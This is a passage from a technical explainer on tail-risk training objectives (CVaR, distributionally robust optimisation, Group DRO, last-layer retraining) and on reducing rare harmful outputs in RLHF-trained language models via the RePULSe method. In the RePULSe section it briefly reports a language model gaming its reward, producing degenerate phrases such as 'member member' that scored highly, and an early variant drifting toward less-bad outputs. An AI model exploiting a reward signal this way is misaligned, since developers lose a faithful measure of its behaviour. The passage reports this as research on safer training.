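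The proof is short. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction e of n examples wrong, so its zero-one loss is 1 on en examples and 0 on the others. CVaR averages the αn highest losses. If e is at least α, all of these are 1, and CVaR is 1. If e is smaller than α, the tail contains all en errors and some correct answers, and CVaR is en/(αn) = e/α. Together:

CVaR = min(1, e/α)

This never falls as e rises, so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest possible CVaR. If that error rate is below α, ERM and CVaR have the same minimisers. If it is α or higher, every classifier has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR gives no basis for choosing between them.

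In the earlier comparison of two detectors, A braked needlessly in 2% of scenes and B missed a pedestrian in 0.01%. At α = 0.1%, the CVaR of the error count is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so a developer who minimises it picks B. With the cost function that assigns 10,000 to a miss, CVaR is 1 for A and 1,000 for B, so the developer picks A instead.

Other forms of DRO have the same weakness. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) showed that a large family of them, which limit a standard kind of divergence from the data, has the same minimisers as ERM under zero-one loss, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 1. *Obtaining Explainable Classification Models using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) reports a related problem for classifiers made of logical rules, which can behave undesirably when trained with a robust version of the two-valued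 loss.

### Choosing a model at random

Zhai and colleagues found that making the classifier random avoids this problem. They consider five models that are each right 90% of the time, with at least four of the five right on every example. At α = 10%, each model alone has a CVaR of 1, because its errors make up exactly the worst 10% of examples. If the system instead picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no example has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, and the CVaR computed from these chances falls to 0.2.

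The number of errors stays the same. Among 1,000 examples, a single model gets a fixed set of 100 wrong. The random choice puts 500 examples at a 20% risk each, and the expected number of errors is again 100. This matters to someone who objects to the same people always bearing the harm, but it does not prevent any harm overall. In this example, a majority vote would do much better. At most one model is wrong on any example, so the vote is always right. (The vote does not contradict the proof about ERM, which compares classifiers within a fixed set. The vote is a new classifier that may lie outside that set.)

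Zhai and colleagues use boosting, which trains models one after another. Each new model is trained with more weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong, with no weight above 1/(αn). The program then sets the probability of using each model. On four benchmark data sets, this method achieved better tail performance than deterministic training, measured by averaging each example's loss over the random choice of model before selecting the tail.

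### Risk within a case and across cases

This result depends on the order of averaging. If we first draw a model for each example and then compute CVaR from the actual results, about 10% of the answers are wrong and CVaR is about 1 again.

The order also matters when the model is deterministic but outcomes are random. For example, two patients with identical records may respond differently to the same treatment. A developer can compute CVaR for each kind of patient separately and average the results, or pool all patients and outcomes and compute a single marginal CVaR. Löhr and colleagues prefer the marginal version for safety, because averaging separate CVaRs can let a good result for some patients offset a terrible result for others.

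Suppose a treatment never harms 99% of patients and always causes a harm of 100 in the other 1%, and a patient's record shows which group they are in. At α = 1%, the marginal CVaR, taken over all patients, is 100. The per-patient CVaR is 0 for the first group and 100 for the second, so it averages 1, the same as the mean harm. The record determines each patient's outcome, so the per-patient CVaR is no different from that patient's expected harm.

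Mandi and colleagues prove that the average per-input CVaR can never exceed the marginal CVaR. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev form, the per-input version allows a different η for each input, while the marginal version uses one η for all inputs, and this restriction can't lower the minimum. Reducing the marginal CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the average per-input CVaR. This is useful because most data sets record only one outcome per input, which isn't enough to estimate a tail for each input without a further model of the outcomes.

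A low marginal CVaR guarantees little to any particular patient. If a group making up 0.01% of patients suffers a harm of 100 each, it contributes only 1 to the marginal CVaR at α = 1%.

### A loss that grades harm

A tail objective needs a loss that takes more than two values and increases with the harm. Log loss takes many values, but it doesn't depend on how much harm an error causes. If a detector gives a probability of 99.9% to a pedestrian who isn't there and the car brakes, the log loss is 6.9. If it gives 40% to a pedestrian who is there and the car drives on, the log loss is 0.92. CVaR on log loss would therefore put the needless braking further into the tail than the missed pedestrian. Multiplying each loss by the cost of the error, 1 for needless braking and 10,000 for a miss, reverses the order, with losses of 6.9 and about 9,200.

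Another drawback of using CVaR on log loss is that it no longer rewards the model for giving true probabilities. In an example by Löhr and colleagues, one outcome has a true probability of 80% and the other 20%, and η is 0.5. Losses below η don't count, so giving the likelier outcome a probability above 61% brings no benefit when it happens and increases the loss when the other outcome happens. The best prediction is therefore 61% and 39%, and with this η it is the same for any true probability above 61%. A scene with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a pedestrian and one with a 1 in 20,000 chance would both get a probability of 39%. A developer who wants to apply Elkan's braking threshold afterwards cannot use such a model.

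The developer also has to decide whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against the best available decision. Mandi and colleagues minimise the tail of regret, which is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best one in hindsight. In their example, one route always takes 30 minutes. Another takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten, but only 5 minutes when a fast tunnel is open. At α = 10%, the CVaR of travel time is 30 minutes for the steady route and 40 for the tunnel route, so minimising it selects the steady route. The CVaR of regret is 25 minutes for the steady route, because a driver who takes it when the tunnel is open misses a chance to save 25 minutes. It is only 10 minutes for the tunnel route, so minimising it selects the tunnel route. Minimising regret may be sensible in logistics, but an ambulance service that cares about late arrivals should use travel time.

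### How few examples count

Only about αn of the n examples carry information about the tail, and *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) treats αn as the effective sample size. For losses between 0 and B, the worst-case error in estimating CVaR is of the order of B/√(αn). With a million scenes, that is about 3% of B at α = 0.1% and 10% of B at α = 0.01%. Changing one example can move the estimate by B/(αn). With the same million scenes, B = 10,000 and α = 0.1%, one missed pedestrian moves it by 10, which is D's entire CVaR.

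D has no misses in 37% of million-scene tests. In those tests, its estimated CVaR is 0 at every α, and it looks better than C.

Löhr and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a simulated car that plans a route from a fixed data set. A short route passes through three hazardous places and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. A planner that minimises CVaR using estimated crash probabilities takes the short route as long as the data contain no crash there, because it estimates the danger as zero. Their own planner uses the highest crash probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the data. After ten crash-free visits to a place, for example, it still allows for a crash probability of 26%, because ten such visits are at least 5% as likely at that probability as at zero. This planner never crashed, however few observations it had. Both planners used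 the same tail objective, so the protection comes from allowing for epistemic uncertainty.

Differential privacy makes the shortage of tail data worse. It limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, but in a tail objective a few records have most of the influence. Mansouri shows that the extra error from this limit also depends on αn, the number of records in the tail, instead of the full sample size n.

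The estimates above assume that losses have an upper limit. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study heavy tails, where the loss need not even have a finite variance. If the average of L^(1+λ) is finite for some λ up to 1, the gap between the trained model's CVaR and the best available one is at most of the order of

(1/α) · (d/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

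Here d measures the flexibility of the candidate models, and the formula leaves out logarithms and the scale of the losses. No method can do substantially better in the worst case without stronger assumptions. As n grows, the bound shrinks at the same rate as the error of an ordinary average, whether the losses have finite variance (λ = 1) or heavier tails. The tail objective adds a factor of 1/α, so reducing α from 1% to 0.01% makes the bound 100 times as large, compared with 10 times for losses with an upper limit.

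Changing a single observation can also reverse which of two models looks better in the data, even when one has a clearly lower true CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case where the probability of drawing a data set this sensitive shrinks only slowly as n grows. They built this worst case for a proof, so it isn't evidence of how often real comparisons are this unstable.

### Wrong labels in the tail

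An objective that concentrates on the highest losses also concentrates on labelling errors. Suppose 0.05% of the labels are wrong. One model has zero loss on every correctly labelled example and a loss of 10 on the rest. A second, useless model has a loss of 2 on everything. The first model has the lower average loss, 0.005 compared with 2. But its CVaR at α = 0.1%, the mean loss over the worst 0.1% of examples, is 10 × 0.0005/0.001 = 5, while the useless model's is still 2. If the share of wrong labels reached α, the first model's CVaR would depend only on mislabelled examples. *DORO* (2021) uses a similar example to show how outliers distort CVaR.

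DORO leaves out a small fraction ε of the data, chosen to make the CVaR of the rest as low as possible. In practice this removes the examples with the highest losses, which carries the same risk as ignoring K examples when minimising the maximum loss. If a developer set ε to one in 100,000 for detector D's million scenes, the method would discard ten of them, including the one with the missed pedestrian, and D's CVaR would be zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also points out that DORO's guarantee relies on unusual assumptions about the losses, whereas robust statistics usually makes assumptions about the data. For estimating a mean, these assumptions amount to a stricter limit on how heavy the data's tail can be.

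More data do not solve the problem. Mulumudi and colleagues propose a median-of-means estimator that also caps extreme losses. If a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, an error of order (Mε)^(λ/(1+λ))/α remains however large the sample is, where M is an upper bound on the average of L^(1+λ). With finite variance (λ = 1), ε = 0.01% and α = 0.1%, this is ten times √M, which can be far more than a typical loss. They add that the method cannot be used directly for models with many parameters.

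The tilted loss makes the conflict clear, because a negative t gives the highest losses the least weight. Li and colleagues used a negative t to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. With 40% of the answers replaced, the typical error on clean test data fell from 2.83 under ERM to 1.10. When high losses come mostly from real dangers rather than mistakes in the data, a positive t helps instead. A two-level version can apply a negative tilt within known groups, to reduce the weight of isolated outliers, and a positive tilt across groups, to give more weight to those with high losses. It needs group labels, and it still treats a danger that appears only once in its group as an outlier.

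### The effect on average performance

A tail objective can reduce the worst losses only if some available model has smaller ones than the model ERM finds. Mandi and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which a model predicts costs or values and a solver then makes the best decision for those predictions. On the standard data, models that did better on average mostly did better in the tail too, and the tail objective made almost no difference. They then altered the data so that some options were attractive on average but bad in 20% of cases. For instance, some road segments had a tenth of their usual cost in 80% of cases and three times their usual cost in the other 20%. The table gives the average regret over the worst 10% of test cases in the altered data.

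| Task | Trained on squared error | Trained on average regret | Trained on tail regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Packing a knapsack | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Choosing a portfolio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The two regret methods use a surrogate for regret. On the first two tasks, the tail objective more than halved the tail regret of the method it modified, but training with plain squared error, which does not take the decisions into account, gave most of that improvement. On shortest paths, the tail objective's further gain over squared error was smaller than the variation between runs.

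Results in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, are also mixed. Wen and colleagues compared several methods on five simulated control problems, each with many variants of differing difficulty. One method, DRM, uses a tail objective over these variants. It had a better average score than ERM on the hardest 10% of variants in four of the five problems. In the fifth, landing a spacecraft with varying engine strength, DRM scored worse than ERM on both the hardest 10% of variants (97 against 186) and the harder half (184 against 243). With ten runs per method, none of the five differences on the hardest 10% exceeds two standard errors. DRM also took about a third longer to run than ERM on the one problem with reported running times.

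Wen and colleagues' own method predicts which variants will be hardest after the next update and trains on those. In the landing problem, it scored 266 on the hardest 10% of variants and 285 on the harder half, both above ERM. Concentrating on hard cases therefore does not have to worsen performance elsewhere, and DRM's problems may come partly from how it selects and weights them. On medical images, Löhr and colleagues' method had a slightly higher mean loss than the alternatives when the images were clean or lightly corrupted, and a lower mean loss when the corruption was severe.

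## Why reweighting the loss may not change a deep network

Cost weights, CVaR and most forms of DRO make some training examples count for more than others. That changes the outcome only if lowering the loss on some examples raises it on others. Many deep networks can fit every training example, which is called interpolation, so they can bring the training loss close to zero on all of them whatever the weights.

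Suppose two networks classify all of a million driving scenes correctly and with near-certainty, including the 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian. One network recognises people, while the other recognises zebra crossings and has memorised the few scenes where a pedestrian stood elsewhere. The average loss, the cost-weighted loss and CVaR are near zero for both networks, so none of these objectives favours the first. Whether training produces the first or the second depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the path gradient descent takes.

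### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end that number had no clear relation to the weights.

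Byrd and Lipton also compared predictions image by image. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote among nine networks with different random starting points. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. Changing the weights therefore seems to matter no more than changing the random start, although the comparison is slightly uneven because voting removes some of the randomness. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

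Reweighting the loss can change a simpler model. A straight line fitted to curved data must be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where, as in Dmochowski and colleagues' example of the two overlapping clouds.

With log loss, the training loss never reaches exactly zero, so the weights always have some influence. If a two-class model gives the right answer a score of z, the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) when z is large. Multiplying by a weight w gives

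w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 256, or about 5.5. That is a large change at the start of training, when scores are near zero. But if the model can separate the classes perfectly, the scores keep growing, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) show this formally for linear classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Weighted and unweighted training approach the same boundary, the one with the widest margin to the nearest examples. Its position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

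The effect of reweighting depends on the shape of the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier demonstrations all used losses that shrink exponentially, as log loss does. If the loss shrinks like 1/z instead, a weight of 16 has the same effect as dividing the score by 16, and that effect doesn't fade as scores grow. With this kind of loss, the final boundary of a linear classifier does depend on the weights.

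### The same solution for any weights

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. The result covers any method that minimises a weighted sum of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes ERM, cost weights and most forms of DRO.

The proof is easiest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than training examples. Each update to the parameters θ has the form

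θ_new = θ_old − (learning rate) · [ q₁ · e₁ · x₁ + … + qₙ · eₙ · xₙ ]

where xᵢ is the input of example i, eᵢ is the model's current error on it and qᵢ is its weight. Whatever the weights are, the update is a sum of multiples of the inputs. The total change since the start is therefore also a sum of multiples of the inputs, or in mathematical terms, it stays in their span. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point in the span fits all the examples. Any method that brings the training error to zero must end there.

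Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The first example has input (1, 1, 0) and answer 3, and the second has input (0, 1, 1) and answer 0. Training can only reach parameters of the form a · (1, 1, 0) + b · (0, 1, 1). Fitting both examples requires 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2 and b = −1, giving the parameters (2, 1, −1). The parameters (3, 0, 0) also fit both examples, but gradient descent can't reach them from zero. Giving the second example 10,000 times the weight changes the path and speed of training, but it still ends at (2, 1, −1).

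Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training error goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and the weights settle at positive values. Exact CVaR training doesn't meet the second condition, because examples outside the tail get zero weight. But if CVaR reaches zero, every loss is zero, and the argument about the span applies.

They demonstrated the result by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. They trained it by ERM, by weighting the two digits equally (the single 1 counted five times as much as each 0) and by Group DRO. All three methods reached zero training loss and ended with the same parameters. This confirms the theorem in a case that meets its conditions, but is not evidence about deep networks.

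Under certain conditions, the parameters of a very wide neural network barely move during training. The network then behaves almost like a linear model, so the same argument works with each example's gradient at the start of training in place of its input. As the layers get wider, the difference between the reweighted network's predictions and those of the network trained by ERM shrinks towards zero. This result assumes squared error, a fully connected network, a small learning rate, unlimited training time, an output layer whose weights start at zero, and a smooth activation function, which rules out the widely used ReLU.

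The internal features of practical networks can change a great deal during training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that results for nearly linear networks may not carry over. They also have no version of the theorem for wide networks trained with log loss and no penalty on the parameters, because the parameters then grow without limit and the linear approximation fails. The theorem explains how the loss weights could stop mattering, but whether they do in a particular network has to be tested by experiment.

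### Group DRO

The best-known experiments are in Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used Group DRO, which aims to minimise the average loss of whichever known group has the highest one. Every group starts with the same weight, and each training step works as follows:

- The program picks a group at random and draws an example from it.
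- It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η sets the step size.
- It rescales all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
- It updates the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight.

If two groups have steady losses of 0.2 and 2.0 and η is 0.1, their weights move from 50% each to 14% and 86% after ten draws from each group. If both losses fall to zero, the multiplier is 1 and the weights stop changing.

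Sagawa and colleagues used three data sets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the answer. In Waterbirds, the model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model identifies blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions.

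They trained each model separately with standard settings, with a much stronger penalty on large parameters (weight decay), and with early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. The table gives accuracy on test data. They report no strong-penalty figures for MultiNLI, where a larger penalty brought no benefit.

| Data set and training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
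|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
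| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, empirical risk minimisation and Group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. On CelebA and MultiNLI, Group DRO had almost no advantage in test accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds its advantage was 17 percentage points, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. A gap of that size suggests that how a real network reaches zero training error can affect its test accuracy, which the theorem rules out for linear models.

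### Why regularisation restores the effect

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It stops the network from fitting every training example, so reducing errors in one group can again increase them in another, and the objective determines which errors remain. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so ERM can get many of them wrong without raising the average loss much. ERM's training accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7%, while Group DRO's was 97.5%.

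Regularisation also makes memorising harder, so a group's training accuracy better predicts its test accuracy. On CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 100% in training to 41.1% in testing with standard settings, but only from 93.4% to 86.7% with the strong penalty. Under ERM, which does not use the weights, regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy.

Fixed weights can work too. Sagawa and colleagues gave each group the same total weight and chose the penalty and stopping time that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0% with fixed weights, against 91.4% with Group DRO and 63.7% with ERM. On CelebA the figures were 83.3%, 88.9% and 47.8%. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did slightly worse than ERM.

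A mild regularisation penalty may not be enough for reweighting to change the network. Zhai and colleagues prove, for wide networks with squared error, that if the regularised training loss still falls below some small ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. In the six-image demonstration, all three methods reached the same parameters with a small penalty and different parameters with one 100 times as large.

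Byrd and Lipton had already found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but they were uneasy about this because the strength of the effect then depends on the penalty, which has nothing to do with the reason for the weights. Even if a developer derives the weights from the costs of errors, the trade-off in the finished model will also depend on the penalty and the stopping time, and no formula gives the right setting for either. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, restored none of the effect.

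### Later tests

Recent work has clarified why stopping early helps. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under ERM, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it couldn't tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With a reweighted loss, it had improved on all four digits by about step 70.

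In their simplified mathematical model, ERM learns to separate classes in a time inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class. If the common classes have 100 times as many examples as the rare ones, the rare ones take about ten times as long to separate. Weighting the loss in inverse proportion to the square root of class size removes this delay, but training ends at the same solution with or without the weights. The model replaces the inputs with freely adjustable features for each training example, so it can describe how fast a network fits its training data but not how well it will do on new cases.

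Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Group DRO with very little data. Eight of their nine settings had 800 training images, with only eight in each minority group. They took networks already trained by ERM and trained them further with Group DRO and strong weight decay. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of the nine settings. In one task, detecting cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, the colour of the image was a misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy on this task rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one version and from 42.1% to 75.6% in another. On the blond hair task, it rose by only one or two points. They compared the results with the original networks and not with ERM using the same weight decay, so the study does not isolate the effect of the group weights.

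The settings also had only two validation images per minority group, so a group's validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender consider such data too unreliable for choosing between models. This is a serious practical limit, because a developer who relies on early stopping or a strong penalty needs enough rare cases to decide when to stop and how strong to make the penalty.

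In six of the nine settings in their study, the method with the highest accuracy averaged over groups added generated images to the training set instead of reweighting the loss. These were altered versions of existing images in which the misleading clue changed but the correct label stayed the same. This result fits the theory, in which the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point. However, the method needs someone to check the generated images, and in the study a network trained on balanced data stood in for the human expert.

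### Retraining only the last layer

Another possibility is that a network trained by ERM already learns the features it needs but combines them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background.

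| Training images with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network that never saw a waterbird on land could recognise birds well when there was no background to mislead it. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may have taught them much about birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar without such pretraining. They placed an easy image above a harder one and let the easy image predict the label perfectly in training. The network then misclassified every example in the worst group, where the two images indicated different labels. Its internal features still contained enough information to classify the harder image when that was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not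 when it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is harder still.

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set that has equal numbers of examples from each group. DFR matched or beat the best existing methods on the standard benchmarks with much less computation. It also largely avoids the interpolation problem, because the last layer has few parameters and the network has not already fitted the held-out examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose loss weights in this setting, where the numbers of examples and trainable parameters are similar.

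Last-layer retraining seems to help mainly when the held-out set is more balanced across groups than the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining had sometimes helped even when nobody had balanced the groups. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set, and it helped a great deal when the mix was more balanced. Two methods that seemed to work without balanced groups turned out to balance them implicitly. The researchers had first suspected that the features of training examples collapse to a single point per class while those of new examples do not, but they found no sign of this on four benchmarks within the usual training time.

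DFR therefore still needs examples of the rare cases, though perhaps not many. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler similarly argue that a few rare examples can be enough once a model has learned most of what it needs from typical ones. But the number can be too small. Delzer and Bender gave DFR only eight images per group in most settings, and worst-group accuracy on one task rose from 1.0% to 1.5%. On a set of ovarian follicle images with 93 per group, it rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that dataset. They reused training images for DFR instead of holding some back, which probably weakened it.

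The network must also have learned the right features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined DFR on medical data. They concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but the model remains susceptible to misleading features.

### Data seen only once

The interpolation argument does not apply directly to pretraining a large language model. The model is trained on most of its text only once, and usually more than one word could come next, so its loss stays well above zero. Trade-offs between examples therefore remain, as Sagawa and colleagues noted of earlier work on generative models.

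Weights that depend only on the input can also fail to change the result if a model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* cites this result from 2000 by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. For example, multiplying the loss on all medical text by 100 doesn't change the best prediction for any medical sentence. The extra weight helps only if the model's capacity, data or training time is limited.

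Weights on particular answers do keep their effect, but they distort the model's probabilities, just as adding rare cases to the training data does.

In practice, networks have limited capacity and data, and developers do reweight the sources of text in pretraining. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proposes a new way to set such weights, with guarantees for a single artificial neuron. It leaves to future work whether the method can compete with existing ones in language-model pretraining.

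Fine-tuning is closer to the older experiments, because a large model makes several passes over a small data set. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models for three epochs on 448 messages between patients and clinicians. The task was to label the purpose of each message, such as giving information or sharing a decision. Some important categories were rare. The table gives the labels' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

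| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |

Group DRO clearly changed these models, but three of the four got worse. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average validation loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301 while the F1 score fell by two points, so a lower loss did not mean better decisions. STaR-DRO smooths the estimates of each group's loss, limits how large the weights can get and never gives an easy group less than its normal weight. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on the three larger models and made no real difference on the smallest. Regularisation also mattered, since raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 with STaR-DRO on the 3-billion-parameter model lowered the validation loss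 in all nine groups.

Researchers are also applying Group DRO to reinforcement learning for language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and weights the groups so that easy and common prompts do not dominate the average. The weights can affect training as long as the model still fails on some training prompts.

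## Average reward and rare harmful outputs in language models

Reweighting can fail in a deep network because the losses being weighted shrink to almost zero. Reinforcement learning for language models can leave rare errors uncorrected for a different reason. The model learns from answers it has just generated, so once harmful answers become rare, it has few of them to learn from.

### What RLHF maximises

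Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. It has three stages:

- Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and keep a copy as a reference.
- People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and it predicts that people will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).
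- The language model writes answers to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The last stage maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(model, reference)

where x is a random training prompt and y is an answer that the model samples. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the reference copy. Penalising it discourages strange text that happens to score well.

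Apart from the penalty, this is an average, as in ERM. Suppose a model's ordinary answers score 2, and one answer in a million is a disaster that scores −10. Replacing the disasters with ordinary answers raises the average by 0.000012, so a barely noticeable improvement in the tone of ordinary answers would raise it more. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even one-in-a-million failures matter.

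### Why corrections become rare

A typical update changes the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to r − b, where r is the answer's score and b is a baseline, such as the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Sampled answers that score below the baseline therefore become less likely. If the model doesn't sample a bad answer, Zhao and colleagues explain, the probability of that answer can fall only indirectly, because other answers become more likely or because the model generalises from similar bad answers.

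We can calculate how much this slows training for a model whose single parameter sets the probability p of a bad answer. If the bad answer scores Δ less than the good one, plain gradient ascent on the average reward lowers p at a rate of about Δ · p² when p is small. One factor of p arises because the bad answer is rare, and the other because the same change in the parameter moves a small probability by less. Halving p from 0.01% to 0.005% therefore takes 100 times as long as halving it from 1% to 0.5%.

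### A second model that looks for bad answers

Zhao and colleagues propose a method called RePULSe, which trains a second language model to produce the answers that the first one should avoid. The second model aims at a target distribution in which an answer's probability is proportional to

p(y|x) · exp(−k · r(x, y))

Here p(y|x) is the main model's probability for the answer, and k sets how strongly the target is weighted towards low scores. The exponential factor is the same as in the tilted loss, with −r as the loss. If the main model gives a good answer (score 2) 99.9% of the time and a bad one (score −6) 0.1% of the time, then with k = 1 the target gives the bad answer about 75% of the time.

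One training step works as follows:

- The second model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
- The program weights each answer by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the second model, and uses the weighted answers to move the second model closer to the target.
- The main model writes its own answers to the prompt.
- The program updates the main model to raise the average reward of its own answers and to lower the probability of the second model's weighted answers.

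The target changes along with the main model, so the search concentrates on bad answers that the main model might still give. Zhao and colleagues chose a training loss that pushes the second model to cover many kinds of bad answer rather than just one.

The first version used an ordinary reinforcement learning update on the bad answers, with their average score as the baseline. This made the less bad answers more likely, and the main model quickly learned to produce them. The final version lowers the probability of all the answers in the weighted sample.

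### Tests of RePULSe

In a deliberately tiny first test, the small language model DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad one almost exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it to a much smaller final value, with nearly the same average reward. The test had no penalty for strange text, and by the end the main model was typically producing phrases such as "member member", which earned high rewards.

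The larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful answers.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Score that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test answers per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
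| Training time per run | about 2 hours on one GPU | just over 4 hours on four GPUs |

RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, so a step takes roughly twice as long. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still had a better trade-off between average return (the reward minus the penalty) and the share of bad answers. On the smaller model, the advantage appeared only among the versions with the fewest bad answers.

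These tests provide little evidence about failures as rare as one in a million, because the ten runs on the smaller model produced only 500,000 test answers in total. Zhao and colleagues also compared CVaR at α = 0.01%, which for one run is the average score of the five lowest-scoring answers.

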